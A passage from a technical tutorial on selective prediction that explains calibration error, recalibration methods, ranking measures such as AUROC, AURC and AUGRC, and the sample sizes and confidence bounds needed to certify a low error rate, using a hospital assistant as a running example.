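- Approximation error is the amount by which the model falls short of the best possible predictor on the accepted cases, for example because it is too small.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. It equals the average chance of being right among the best possible choice of cases at that coverage, minus the average among the cases the score actually chose.
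- Sampling error comes from testing on a finite number of cases, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- Slack covers imperfect training and any difference between the training data and the cases in use.

The printed formula for approximation error doesn't quite measure the shortfall it is meant to. In a two-class problem, it is the difference between the chance that the model is right and the chance that the true class is 1. Suppose class 1 has a probability of 0.4 for every case and a model always predicts class 1. The formula gives an approximation error of zero, but predicting the other class would be right 60% of the time instead of 40%, so the actual shortfall is 0.2. The budget then adds up to 0.4, while the gap at 40% coverage is 0.6, so the inequality fails. Replacing the zero with 0.2 makes it hold. The budget is still a good checklist, and the mistake doesn't affect the ranking term,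 which is the one that matters for calibration.

In the example with scores A and B, each answer is either right or wrong, so the whole gap is ranking error. At 30% coverage, the gap is 3 percentage points for A and zero for B. At 50% coverage, it is still 3 points for A but 8 for B.

A strictly increasing recalibration can't change these numbers, because it keeps the answers in the same order. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) confirms this in experiments on image and text classifiers. The paper measures ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. One of the methods it tests, beta calibration, fits a smooth rising curve. Applying this method to the confidence alone left AUROC unchanged to two decimal places for nearly every model.

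*Histogram binning*, by contrast, sorts confidences into bins, often ten, and replaces each confidence with the share of right answers that its bin had on labelled data. Rabanser and Papernot list it among the order-preserving methods in one passage but warn in another that it destroys the order within each bin. The warning is correct, because all the answers in a bin get the same confidence.

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* shows that reducing calibration error can make confidence scores worse at ranking predictions. Histogram binning, fitted to predict whether the model's top prediction is right, was the best method overall for reducing ECE, but it lowered AUROC in most cases. The trade-off was large for RoBERTa language models sorting Yahoo questions by topic. Their average ECE fell from 19.6% to 0.6%, while AUROC fell from 78.6% to 67.9% for the smaller model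 and from 79.1% to 73.0% for the larger one. The paper recommends histogram binning for calibration, but a method with continuous output for ranking predictions.

The damage can be worst when the target error rate is low. With ten bins of equal width, every answer with a confidence above 0.9 gets the same new value. A threshold can then no longer separate answers that were at 0.999 from answers that were at 0.91, so the risk floor rises to the bin's average error rate.

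*Temperature scaling*, the most common method, is in between. It divides the model's logits by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. This preserves the order of the confidences when there are two classes, but may not when there are more. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two classes, and another has 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of nine others. The first has the higher confidence. At T = 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the confidences become 0.69 and 0.93, so the second image now has the higher confidence.

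Rabanser and Papernot consider this re-ranking inherently limited. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. The effect can be larger with more classes. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* reports that AUROC rose from 80.5% to 85.9% after temperature scaling for ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Rabanser and Papernot report that vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling, two methods that adjust each class separately, consistently lower AUROC, but the AUROC table in the many-classes paper has many cases where both raise it. These methods can also change which class the model predicts, so the AUROCs before and after scaling are based on partly different answers.

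New information about individual cases reduces ranking error most reliably. On CIFAR-100, the largest reductions in the gap came from averaging five separately trained networks. The average confidence drops where the networks disagree, which moves doubtful cases down the list. The correctness probe of Phillips and colleagues works on the same principle. Rabanser and Papernot also describe a way to test whether the ranking can still improve. An engineer trains a second model to predict, case by case, whether the first one will be wrong. There is room for improvement if the second model's predictions are better than the first model's own confidence.

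### Errors hidden at the confident end

ECE averages over all answers, which makes it insensitive to the ones that matter at a low target. Suppose the hospital's assistant attaches a confidence of 0.99 to 30% of its answers, and 3% of those are wrong. The hospital releases them expecting an error rate of 1% and gets three times as many errors. These answers contribute only

0.3 × |0.97 − 0.99| = 0.006

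to ECE. If the other answers are perfectly calibrated, 0.006 is the whole ECE, and it would look excellent in a published table. Histogram binning, in the version that did best in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, gave averages between 0.0012 and 0.0139 for the various families of models and datasets.

ECE does limit how far the error rate of the confident answers an operator releases can exceed their average stated error rate. If the released answers are a share c of all answers, the excess is at most ECE ÷ c. To guarantee an excess of no more than half a percentage point at 30% coverage, an operator would need an ECE of 0.0015 or less, and only one of those averages is that low. At 10% coverage, the ECE would have to be 0.0005 or less.

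ECE is also easy to improve without helping the operator. In the first table above, recalibrating the two less confident groups would cut ECE from 0.065 to 0.010, but the most confident group would still err at three times its stated rate.

Counting errors among the released answers is a far more sensitive check. If the hospital releases 300 answers with a stated error rate of 1%, it should expect about 3 to be wrong. If the true rate is 3%, it would find about 9 errors. The chance of finding 9 or more at a true rate of 1% is below 0.5%.

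### Why ECE is hard to estimate

So far the example has used exact accuracies, but an evaluator has only a sample, and the ECE computed from it depends heavily on how the bins are chosen.

Calibration errors that cancel within a wide bin don't show up in ECE. With ten bins of equal width, all confidences from 0.9 to 1 share one bin. Suppose half the answers in that bin have a confidence of 0.99, half have 0.91, and both halves are right 95% of the time. The average confidence and the accuracy are then both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. But an operator who releases only the answers at 0.99 gets an error rate of 5% rather than the 1% their confidence implies.

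Narrow bins have the opposite problem of overstating miscalibration. With few answers in each bin, observed accuracy differs from true accuracy by chance, and the formula counts differences in either direction as miscalibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a 90% chance of being right on every answer, so its true ECE is zero. With 1,000 answers split into 10 bins of 100, its computed ECE will average about 0.024, four times the 0.006 that concealed a tripled error rate. With 50 bins of 20, it will average about 0.051.

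Chatterjee and Barber analyse this bias for the squared version of ECE, which averages the squares of the gaps. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, K equal bins and n answers, the expected result is about K/(6n) instead of zero. More data removes the bias only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. An evaluator who uses one bin for every 20 answers can expect a result of about 0.008 for this model, whatever the size of the test set.

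There is also a more basic obstacle, which no choice of bins gets around. Chatterjee and Barber restate an earlier impossibility result. Take any method of estimating the squared ECE, and any value c in the interior of the range of confidences that the model can produce. There are populations on which the method's average result differs from the truth by at least, or as near as one likes to,

c(1 − c) ÷ 2

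At c = 0.5 this is 0.125, and it doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

Two imaginary models show why a sample alone can't guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error. Both give confidences near 0.5. Each of the first model's answers has an even chance of being right, so its calibration error is zero. For the second model, the confidence range is divided into extremely narrow strips, and a coin toss decided in advance whether the answers in each strip are all right or all wrong. Its accuracy at any given confidence is therefore either 0 or 1, which differs from the stated confidence by 0.5, so its squared ECE is 0.25. But if the strips are so narrow that no two sampled answers fall into the same one, the samples from both models look like coin tosses. An estimator must then give the same result for both on average, so its average estimate must be off by at least 0.125 for one of them.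 The same argument applies to a larger sample if the strips are made narrower.

Real models are unlikely to behave like this, and an evaluator who assumes that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence can do much better. Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, *rankECE*, takes advantage of this. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, computes the residual r for each (1 − s if the answer is right, −s if it is wrong), and multiplies each residual by its neighbour's:

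rankECE = (1/n) × Σ r_i × r_{i+1}

Suppose two neighbours each have a confidence of 0.8 and a true chance of 0.6 of being right. Each residual is +0.2 with probability 0.6 and −0.8 with probability 0.4, which averages −0.2. Because the two outcomes are independent, the product of the residuals averages (−0.2)², or 0.04, which is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Squaring a single residual would give 0.28 on average, because it also includes the randomness of the outcome. Multiplying neighbours' residuals removes that randomness on average, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose bins.

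On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE and falls short of it by no more than (V + 1) ÷ n, where V is the total up-and-down movement of the gap across the range of confidences. A smooth model has a small V, so a few hundred answers make the shortfall negligible, but V is so large for the model with the narrow strips that the bound is useless. The basic formula assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, which excludes models that report round numbers such as 90%, but an appendix extends it to ties.

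Chatterjee and Barber compared rankECE with binned estimates that used four ways of choosing the number of bins. They tested them on four pretrained models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, drawing 100 samples at each size, from 100 to 10,000 reviews. rankECE came substantially closer to the reference value than the binned estimates. Ten bins worked well for two of the models and poorly for the other two, and one bin per 20 reviews gave results that were persistently too high. The reference value was itself a binned estimate, corrected for bias and computed on 50,000 reviews. This makes the comparison weaker evidence than their simulations, where they knew the true value and rankECE also did better.

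A better estimate of overall calibration still won't reveal the hospital's problem. The confident answers are wrong three times as often as stated, but squaring shrinks this small gap, so they add only 0.3 × 0.02² = 0.00012 to the squared ECE. For a calibrated model with confidences near 0.9, chance alone moves rankECE by about 0.003 on a sample of 1,000 answers, more than twenty times as much.

### When an operator needs calibrated probabilities

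None of this makes calibration useless. If the confidences really are calibrated, an operator can meet a target by releasing only the answers with s ≥ 1 − α. At each confidence level the error rate is 1 − s, which is never above α for a released answer, so the average can't be above α either:

selective risk = average of (1 − s) over the released answers ≤ α

The operator can also lower the threshold further, until the average of 1 − s reaches α. This increases the number of answers under score B from 300 to 316. Neither step requires new labels. But the argument holds only if the scores are calibrated at high scores and for the cases now arriving, which a low ECE on last year's test set doesn't establish.

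Probabilities are most useful when the time lost to an abstention or a wrong answer changes. When an abstention took 5 minutes and a wrong answer 500, Chow's rule limited each answer's chance of error to 0.01. Suppose that at night, with one pharmacist on duty, an abstention takes 15 minutes, which raises the limit to 0.03. If the confidences are calibrated, the hospital only has to lower its threshold from 0.99 to 0.97. With a score that only ranks the answers, it has to go back to labelled cases to find the threshold for the new limit.

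Sometimes the user needs the probability itself. Fisch and colleagues describe software that predicts from a CT scan whether a patient will develop lung cancer within six years. For a patient with a 30% risk, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but a doctor who knew the risk was 30% might treat the patient quite differently than one who saw only the prediction.

### Calibration among the answers given

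For users like this doctor, Fisch and colleagues propose a different aim for abstention. Their system withholds a prediction when its *confidence* is likely to be unreliable, even if the confidence is high. The corresponding measure is *selective calibration error*. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, write it in terms of whether the top prediction is right. In its simplest form it is

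average of |P(right | s, answered) − s| over the answers given

Selective calibration error is ECE computed only on the questions the system answers, which removes the dilution described above. If the hospital's assistant answers only the 30% of questions on which its confidence is 0.99, its selective calibration error is 0.02 instead of 0.006.

Fisch and colleagues trained a small network to decide which predictions to withhold, using training data deliberately distorted to show it many kinds of unreliable confidence. They tested it on corrupted photographs and on 1,337 lung scans from a hospital outside the training data. Averaged over coverage levels, it reduced selective calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with common alternatives such as withholding the least confident predictions. Zollo and colleagues found that much of the possible improvement comes from recalibrating the confidences,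 and that training recalibration and selection together works better than either alone.

A system can have a low selective calibration error and still miss its target error rate. If it answers the 500 questions that score A ranks highest, using score A's calibrated confidences, its selective calibration error can be zero while its selective risk is 3%. Selecting cases to reduce selective calibration error can even raise the error rate. Zollo and colleagues give the example of two sets of cases that both have a confidence of 0.7, where the model is right 99% of the time on the first and 70% of the time on the second. A system that selects for calibration rejects the first set, because the confidence doesn't match the accuracy, and keeps the second. An operator with a 1% target would want to keep the first set and reject the second.

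### What the Brier score and log loss add

The constant forecast of 0.80 has an ECE of zero because ECE isn't a *proper scoring rule*. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability of each case, so hiding behind an average costs points. Two such rules are common. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, they are

Brier score = average of (s − y)²

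log loss = average of −ln s for right answers and −ln(1 − s) for wrong ones

Lower is better for both. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term that is smaller when the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. For calibrated confidences only the second term remains, and it equals the average of s(1 − s). For score A this is

0.5 × 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.095

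The same calculation for the other calibrated forecasts gives:

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Coverage at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0% |
| Score A | 0 | 0.095 | 0.316 | 0% |
| Score B | 0 | 0.130 | 0.389 | 32% |

Both rules score the constant forecast as worse than the other two, a difference ECE can't detect. Both also rank score A above score B, although B is better for an operator with a 1% target. This is because they count every case, and A does better on the doubtful ones. The 15 confident errors that make A unusable at 1% account for less than a sixth of its Brier score, while B's middle group, most of which the operator would never release, accounts for more than 60% of B's.

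Log loss is more sensitive than the Brier score at high confidence. A wrong answer can add at most 1 to the sum behind the Brier score, whether its confidence was 0.99 or 0.9999. Under log loss it adds 4.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and 9.2 at 0.9999, with no upper limit. If 30% of answers have a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.97, the mismatch adds 0.00012 to the Brier score and about 0.004 to log loss. Relative to totals like those in the table, the increase in log loss is roughly ten times as large, though still only about 1% of the total. A single wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 makes log loss infinite, so one error in score B's top group would put B last however well it did on everything else.

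## Comparing uncertainty methods: what AUROC and area scores hide

The Brier score and log loss require probabilities, but researchers who compare uncertainty scores for selective systems often use measures that need only the ranking of the answers and a record of which ones are wrong. The common ones are AUROC, AURC, excess AURC and AUGRC, and each summarizes the whole ranking in one number. In the example of 1,000 answers, score A beats score B on all four, although B can answer 32% of the questions at a 1% error rate and A can't meet that rate at any coverage.

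### How to compute the four measures

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones in pairs:

AUROC = P(the right answer has the more confident score) + ½ × P(the two scores tie)

A random order gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. The 800 right and 200 wrong answers in the example form 160,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If a tie counts as half, score A ranks the right answer higher in 139,000 pairs and score B in 125,000, so their AUROCs are 0.869 and 0.781.

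AURC is the area under the risk–coverage curve. If R_k is the error rate among the k most confident of N answers,

AURC = (1/N) × (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N)

AURC is the selective risk an operator would get on average by picking a coverage at random. Lower is better. *Excess AURC* subtracts the AURC of a perfect score, which for a model with error rate μ is approximately μ + (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ), or 0.021 in the example.

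AUGRC comes from Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. It replaces selective risk with what they call generalised risk, the number of wrong answers given divided by all cases received, and averages that over all coverages. For a model with accuracy a,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

AUGRC is the chance that an incoming question gets a wrong answer when the operator picks the coverage at random. For two random answers, the chance that either both are wrong or the only wrong one has the higher confidence score is twice the AUGRC, although Traub and colleagues describe it as the AUGRC itself.

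| Measure | Better if | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | higher | 0.869 | 0.781 |
| AURC | lower | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Excess AURC | lower | 0.039 | 0.053 |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Coverage at a 1% target | higher | 0% | 32% |

### Why the unusable score comes out ahead

AURC weights every coverage from 0 to 100% equally. Score B has the lower selective risk at coverages up to 35%, which gives it an AURC advantage of 0.010 over that range. Above 35% it has a disadvantage of 0.024, but an operator with a 1% error target would never use it at those coverages. About 86% of B's AURC comes from its middle group of 500 answers, and that operator would release only 16 of them.

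AUROC has the same problem, because most pairs contain at least one answer that a strict threshold would withhold. Even a very high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low error rate at a strict threshold. Suppose a score ranks all 800 right answers and 25 wrong ones at the top in random order, with the other 175 wrong answers below them. Its AUROC is 0.94, but about 3% of the answers given are wrong however strict the threshold. Another score might rank 300 right answers first, then all 200 wrong ones, then the other 500 right ones. Its AUROC is 0.375, which is worse than chance, but a system using it could answer 303 questions with 3 errors, an error rate just under 1%.

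This also happens with real models. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 image classifiers on ImageNet. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. But no threshold brought EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate below 5%, while ViT-B/32-SAM stayed below 5% at every coverage under 50%.

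Comparisons are harder still when models differ in accuracy. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict share prices. One is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who acted only on the second model's 0.6 predictions would never lose, while the first model is wrong 5% of the time at any threshold. Yet the first model has the better AURC (0.05 against 0.23) and AUGRC (0.025 against 0.18). AUROC and excess AURC correctly rank the second model higher, but both failed to identify score B as the better score.

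Galil et al. and Traub et al. both report that excess AURC depends on accuracy, although it was meant to measure only the quality of the ranking.

*ShiftGuard* (2026), which evaluates image classifiers, reports AUROC and AURC together with the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. In the example, all four coverages are too high for a 1% target:

| Coverage | Selective risk, score A | Selective risk, score B |
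|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 70% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 14.4% | 16.7% |

### The dispute over confident errors

Traub and colleagues have a different complaint about AURC, which is that it gives too much weight to confident errors. An error in position k of the ranking adds (1/N) × (1/k + … + 1/N) to AURC. To AUGRC it adds (N − k + ½)/N², by the formula of Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* For 1,000 answers, this gives:

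| Position of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0075 | 0.0010 |
| 10th | 0.0047 | 0.0010 |
| 100th | 0.0023 | 0.0009 |
| 500th | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| 900th | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

AURC weights an error on the most confident prediction about eleven times as heavily as one in the middle of the confidence ranking, while AUGRC weights it only twice as heavily.

According to Traub and colleagues, a measure for comparing selective systems should improve whenever accuracy or ranking quality, which they measure by AUROC, improves and the other stays the same. AURC can violate this requirement. Suppose two systems each answer ten questions. System C gets its most confident and least confident answers wrong, while system D gets its fourth, fifth and sixth most confident answers wrong. C has higher accuracy (80% against 70%) and a higher AUROC (0.50 against 0.43), but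 D has the better, lower AURC (0.259 against 0.303). AUGRC, for which lower is also better, favors C (0.100 against 0.165).

Their real-data example uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and two uncertainty scores. The first, DG-Res, comes from a network trained to output a measure of doubt about its own prediction. The second, MCD-PE, runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures the entropy of the averaged prediction. The DG-Res system had better accuracy and AUROC but worse AURC. The researchers attribute the worse AURC to a few high-confidence errors among the system's 446. Four of these produce the first four peaks in its selective risk, up to a coverage of about 27%. When they ranked 13 scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, DG-Res rose from eighth place to third and MCD-PE fell from fifth to seventh.

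The researchers then looked at the photographs with the most confident errors under both scores. Many were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may amplify the effect of mistakes in the test labels.

Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of six datasets. The rankings by each measure were stable across 500 resamplings of the test data, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. But the change doesn't show which ranking an operator should use.

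When the target error rate is strict, the supposed fault of AURC can be an advantage. System D can answer three of its ten questions without an error, while system C's selective risk never falls below 11%. An operator with a 5% target would therefore have to choose D, despite its lower accuracy and AUROC. Choosing the system by AURC would also select D, but choosing by AUGRC would not.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, evaluated Android malware detectors over 30 months of new apps. They chose excess AURC over AUGRC because AUGRC gives less weight to selective risk at low coverage, the region they cared about. Confident errors are especially dangerous in this setting because the app goes through without an analyst seeing it. One method, CADE, treats an app as suspicious if it lies far from the typical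 members of its class, but its errors were concentrated among apps close to those typical members. In practice, the two measures ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

However, the CIFAR-10 case shows that AURC's weighting doesn't suit a strict operator either. The test set has 10,000 photographs, so at 27% coverage DG-Res made about 4 errors in 2,700 answers, an error rate of 0.15%. A 1% target would have allowed 27 errors. An operator running at that coverage would release all four errors wherever they ranked among the 2,700 answers, but AURC penalises them heavily because they rank near the top by confidence.

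Once an operator has fixed the coverage, each error among the m released answers should have the same weight, 1/m, and errors in withheld answers should have zero weight. But AURC weights some released errors much more than others, and both areas count errors in withheld answers.

At a target of 0.1%, the four errors would exceed the limit, so the result would depend on whether those photographs are labeled correctly. Giving confident errors less weight would then be the wrong remedy, since someone can recheck four labels in a few minutes.

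All of these measures also count every error equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, even when their errors differ in severity. Suppose two versions of the hospital assistant each make errors in positions 50 and 600. The first makes a harmless slip in position 50 and gives a dangerous dose in position 600, and the second does the reverse. Their risk–coverage curves are identical, but at 30% coverage only the second version releases the dangerous dose. The paper also proves that AURC and an area based on error severity can rank two systems in opposite orders.

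### Estimating AURC from a limited sample

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, ask what AURC would be over the whole population of cases, and how well a sample estimates it. If c is the coverage at which the system first releases a particular answer, they show that

AURC = average of −ln(c) × loss

where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The weight −ln(c) averages 1 over all answers. It is 4.6 for an answer that the system first releases at 1% coverage, 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 90%.

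An evaluator with n test answers has to estimate c from the answer's position. The usual formula for AURC does this implicitly by giving position k the weight 1/k + … + 1/n. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is generally biased but approaches the true value as the sample grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to √(ln n ÷ n), only slightly slower than the usual 1/√n.

The weights are most uncertain for the most confident answers. By their formula, the weight of an answer in the middle of a sample of 1,000 has a mean squared error of about 0.001, compared with about 1.6 for the most confident answer. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the error for the most confident answer, because some answer always ranks first and its true c remains uncertain. The effect on AURC still shrinks as the sample grows, because that answer makes up a smaller share of it.

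They tested the estimates on image classifiers and on models that predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews, dividing the test sets into samples of 8 to 1,024 cases. The usual formula converged on the value for the full test set. The SELE score, a simpler approximation that Franc and colleagues proposed as a lower bound, was too low, and doubling it usually made it too high. Evaluators therefore have little reason to use either approximation when they can compute AURC directly.

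But convergence doesn't make small differences in AURC reliable. In a sample of 1,000, a single wrong answer ranked first adds 0.0075 to AURC, more than half the difference between scores A and B. Values from different papers are also hard to compare because their scales vary. Traub and colleagues multiply AURC by 1,000, and Jürgens and colleagues report it relative to the AURC of a random order. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* integrates from a coverage of 1/n and divides by the width of that range.

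### Measures for the low-risk end

The simplest remedy is to report coverage at several target error rates. Jürgens and colleagues do this alongside AURC, and also check that the realised error rate on held-out data stays within each target. An evaluator interested in 1% might report coverage at 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The neighbouring values show how much coverage depends on the exact target, which matters for a score like A, with which the system can answer no questions at 1% but most at 5%.

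Coverage at a target error rate also separates models that otherwise look similar. Galil and colleagues compared their 523 classifiers at a 1% error rate. Only vision transformers, one family of networks, could answer on more than 30% of the images, and the best reached 47%.

A *partial area* averages over a limited range of coverages. Galil and colleagues give a version of AURC that uses only the coverages an application requires. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some levels of risk or coverage are irrelevant. Averaged over coverages up to 30%, selective risk is 3% for score A and zero for score B, so this partial area correctly favors B for a 1% target.

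The result depends on where the range ends. Score B has the better partial AURC if the range ends below about 61% coverage, and score A does if it ends above that. For partial AUGRC, the switch happens at about 49%. An evaluator who picks the range after seeing the curves can therefore choose which score wins, so the operator should fix the range beforehand, based on the target and the coverage the service needs.

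A partial area can also hide a missed target. Score B's selective risk averages 0.7% over coverages up to 40%, which is below a 1% limit, but a system running at 40% coverage would be wrong on 5% of its answers. The average is low only because it includes stricter thresholds that the operator isn't using.

Some partial areas leave out the confident end. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that the order among highly confident cases often means little, and they restrict their area to low-confidence thresholds. They designed it as a training objective to improve calibration. If it were used to choose a score at a 1% target, it would omit the thresholds that matter.

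Publishing the whole risk–coverage curve avoids having to choose a range. Readers can then find the coverage at any target error rate and see where two curves cross, which a single number does not show. For example, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a rule for withholding predictions that had a favourable area because it did well at 50% to 70% coverage, even though it was worse than its rival at 80%.

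The curve needs confidence intervals to show how much of its shape could be due to chance. The same paper reports 95% intervals for its area, computed by *bootstrapping*, which here means drawing 200 new test sets from the original one, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the area for each. An evaluator can apply this method to each point of a curve, but it fails where there are no errors. All 300 answers in score B's top group are right, so every resample of them also has an error rate of zero, and the interval has no width. Yet a system with a true error rate of 1% would get 300 answers in a row right about 5% of the time. At this end of the curve, the evaluator needs an upper confidence bound calculated from the number of answers and errors.

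### Matching the measure to the decision

Researchers developing a general method often have no target error rate, so a measure that covers all thresholds is reasonable for them. AUGRC suits those who want to judge the model and its score together. AUROC isolates the ranking, which is why Galil and colleagues found it useful for comparing hundreds of models with different accuracies. A researcher developing scores for strict targets would do better with a partial area, or with AURC if the range is unknown. A method that improves AUGRC by ranking doubtful cases better may not improve the ranking of confident errors.

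An operator choosing between finished methods usually has a target error rate. The comparison should then use coverage at that rate and at nearby rates, measured on the operator's own cases. The uncertainty score that does best in this comparison may well differ from the one with the best published AUROC.

This choice can require many labels, even when the methods make the same predictions. Kuboyama compares two common confidence scores, the highest class probability and the margin between the two highest. Suppose an image classifier gives one photograph probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 for three classes, and another 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. The first photograph has the higher top probability, but the second has the larger margin, 0.32 against 0.21. The choice of score therefore changes which predictions the system releases, even though the predictions stay the same.

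Kuboyama tested three such scores on ten combinations of image classifier and dataset, with 10,000 images each. The procedure revealed labels one at a time and stopped when no possible values of the remaining labels could change which score had the best AUGRC. This took 68% to 91% of the labels. When the procedure could accept any score whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the best, it needed 50% to 67%. These percentages are high partly because the procedure stops only when the result on the full test set is certain. An evaluator who accepts a small chance of choosing wrongly could often stop earlier.

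Fixing the coverage reduces the number of labels the comparison needs. Kuboyama shows that the procedure also works for selective risk at a fixed coverage, where each released answer has a weight of 1/m. If two scores release the same prediction, its label affects both equally and can't change which is better. Suppose each score releases 300 of 1,000 answers and they have 240 in common. The evaluator needs labels only for the 60 answers that only the first score releases and the 60 that only the second releases. These 120 labels are enough to determine which score has the lower error rate on this test set, but measuring either score's error rate still requires labels for all 300 answers it releases.

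Neither AUROC nor any of the area measures is suitable for approving a deployment, because they describe a ranking, while the operator runs a particular threshold. The hospital assistant would have the same AURC whether its threshold was 0.12 or 0.31, although the second could release many more wrong answers. Traub and colleagues similarly reserve area measures for developing methods and use selective risk at a chosen threshold for applications. The approval should rest on the number of wrong answers released at the threshold the operator will use, with an upper confidence bound, on cases that nobody used to choose the score or set the threshold.

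## Planning the test set: how many labels, and how accurate

To claim an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, an operator needs at least 299 accepted answers, all correct. A single wrong answer raises the number to 473. Both figures assume that the labels are correct, but in many public test sets more than 1% of labels are wrong.

### A test that finds no errors

Suppose the hospital fixes its threshold and then collects 299 new answers that the assistant would release. A pharmacist checks them all and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of finding no errors in 299 answers would be (1 − p)²⁹⁹, which is 22% at p = 0.5%, just under 5% at p = 1% and 0.2% at p = 2%.

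The 95% *upper confidence bound* is the error rate at which so good a result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n answers without an error gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996, and statisticians call the shortcut the *rule of three*. *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology* (Iyer, 2015) reports that after 10 trials without an error, the exact bound is 26% and the shortcut gives 30%, but that the shortcut works well from about 30 trials. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9. A 1% claim therefore needs 459 answers without an error at 99% confidence, compared with 299 at 95%.

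The 95% applies to the test procedure, not to this particular assistant. If twenty hospitals ran the same test on systems with a true error rate of just over 1%, about one would see no errors and wrongly approve its system.

### Allowing for a few errors

When the test does find errors, the *Clopper–Pearson bound* applies the same reasoning. For x errors in n answers, it is the value of p that solves

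P(at most x errors in n answers, if the true rate is p) = 0.05

Software usually computes the upper bound for x errors in n answers as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. The hospital assistant that got 3 of 300 answers wrong had an observed error rate of 1%, but the upper bound on its true error rate is 2.6%.

Solving for n instead gives the number of accepted answers that a claim needs. The figures in brackets are the incoming cases that the hospital would have to collect at 30% coverage, which is the number of accepted answers divided by 0.3:

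| Errors found | 5% target | 1% target | 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 (197) | 299 (997) | 2,995 (9,984) |
| 1 | 93 (310) | 473 (1,577) | 4,742 (15,807) |
| 2 | 124 (414) | 628 (2,094) | 6,294 (20,980) |

At 10% coverage, getting 299 accepted answers would take 2,990 cases. If the threshold is already fixed, the pharmacist needs to label only the accepted answers. If the hospital also wants to draw the risk–coverage curve, or labels the cases before choosing a threshold, the figures in brackets give the number of labels needed.

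The table applies only if the threshold was chosen without using these labels. An operator who chooses the threshold using the same labeled answers needs more answers. At a 5% target and 90% confidence, 45 answers without an error are enough for a fixed threshold. Zhou and Wang (2026) calculate in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* that searching over 200 candidate thresholds raises the number to 149.

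The operator also has to choose a row before starting. Suppose the hospital plans for 299 answers, finds one error and then extends the test to 473. A system with a true error rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

The choice of bound makes a large difference when the target error rate is low. Some methods for setting thresholds use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1 and ignores the fact that an answer is either right or wrong. By Zhou and Wang's formula, it requires at least ln(1/0.05) ÷ (2α²) answers without an error, where α is the target error rate. At a 1% target that is 14,979 answers, compared with 299 for Clopper–Pearson. In their simulation with 200 answers and a true error rate of 10%, the average upper bound was 18.7% with Hoeffding's inequality and 14.3% with Clopper–Pearson. An operator who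 counts right and wrong answers therefore has no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality.

### When the true rate is just below the target

A good system can easily fail the smallest test in the table. If the assistant's true error rate is 0.5%, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of getting 299 answers right in a row, so the hospital would probably reject a system that meets its requirement.

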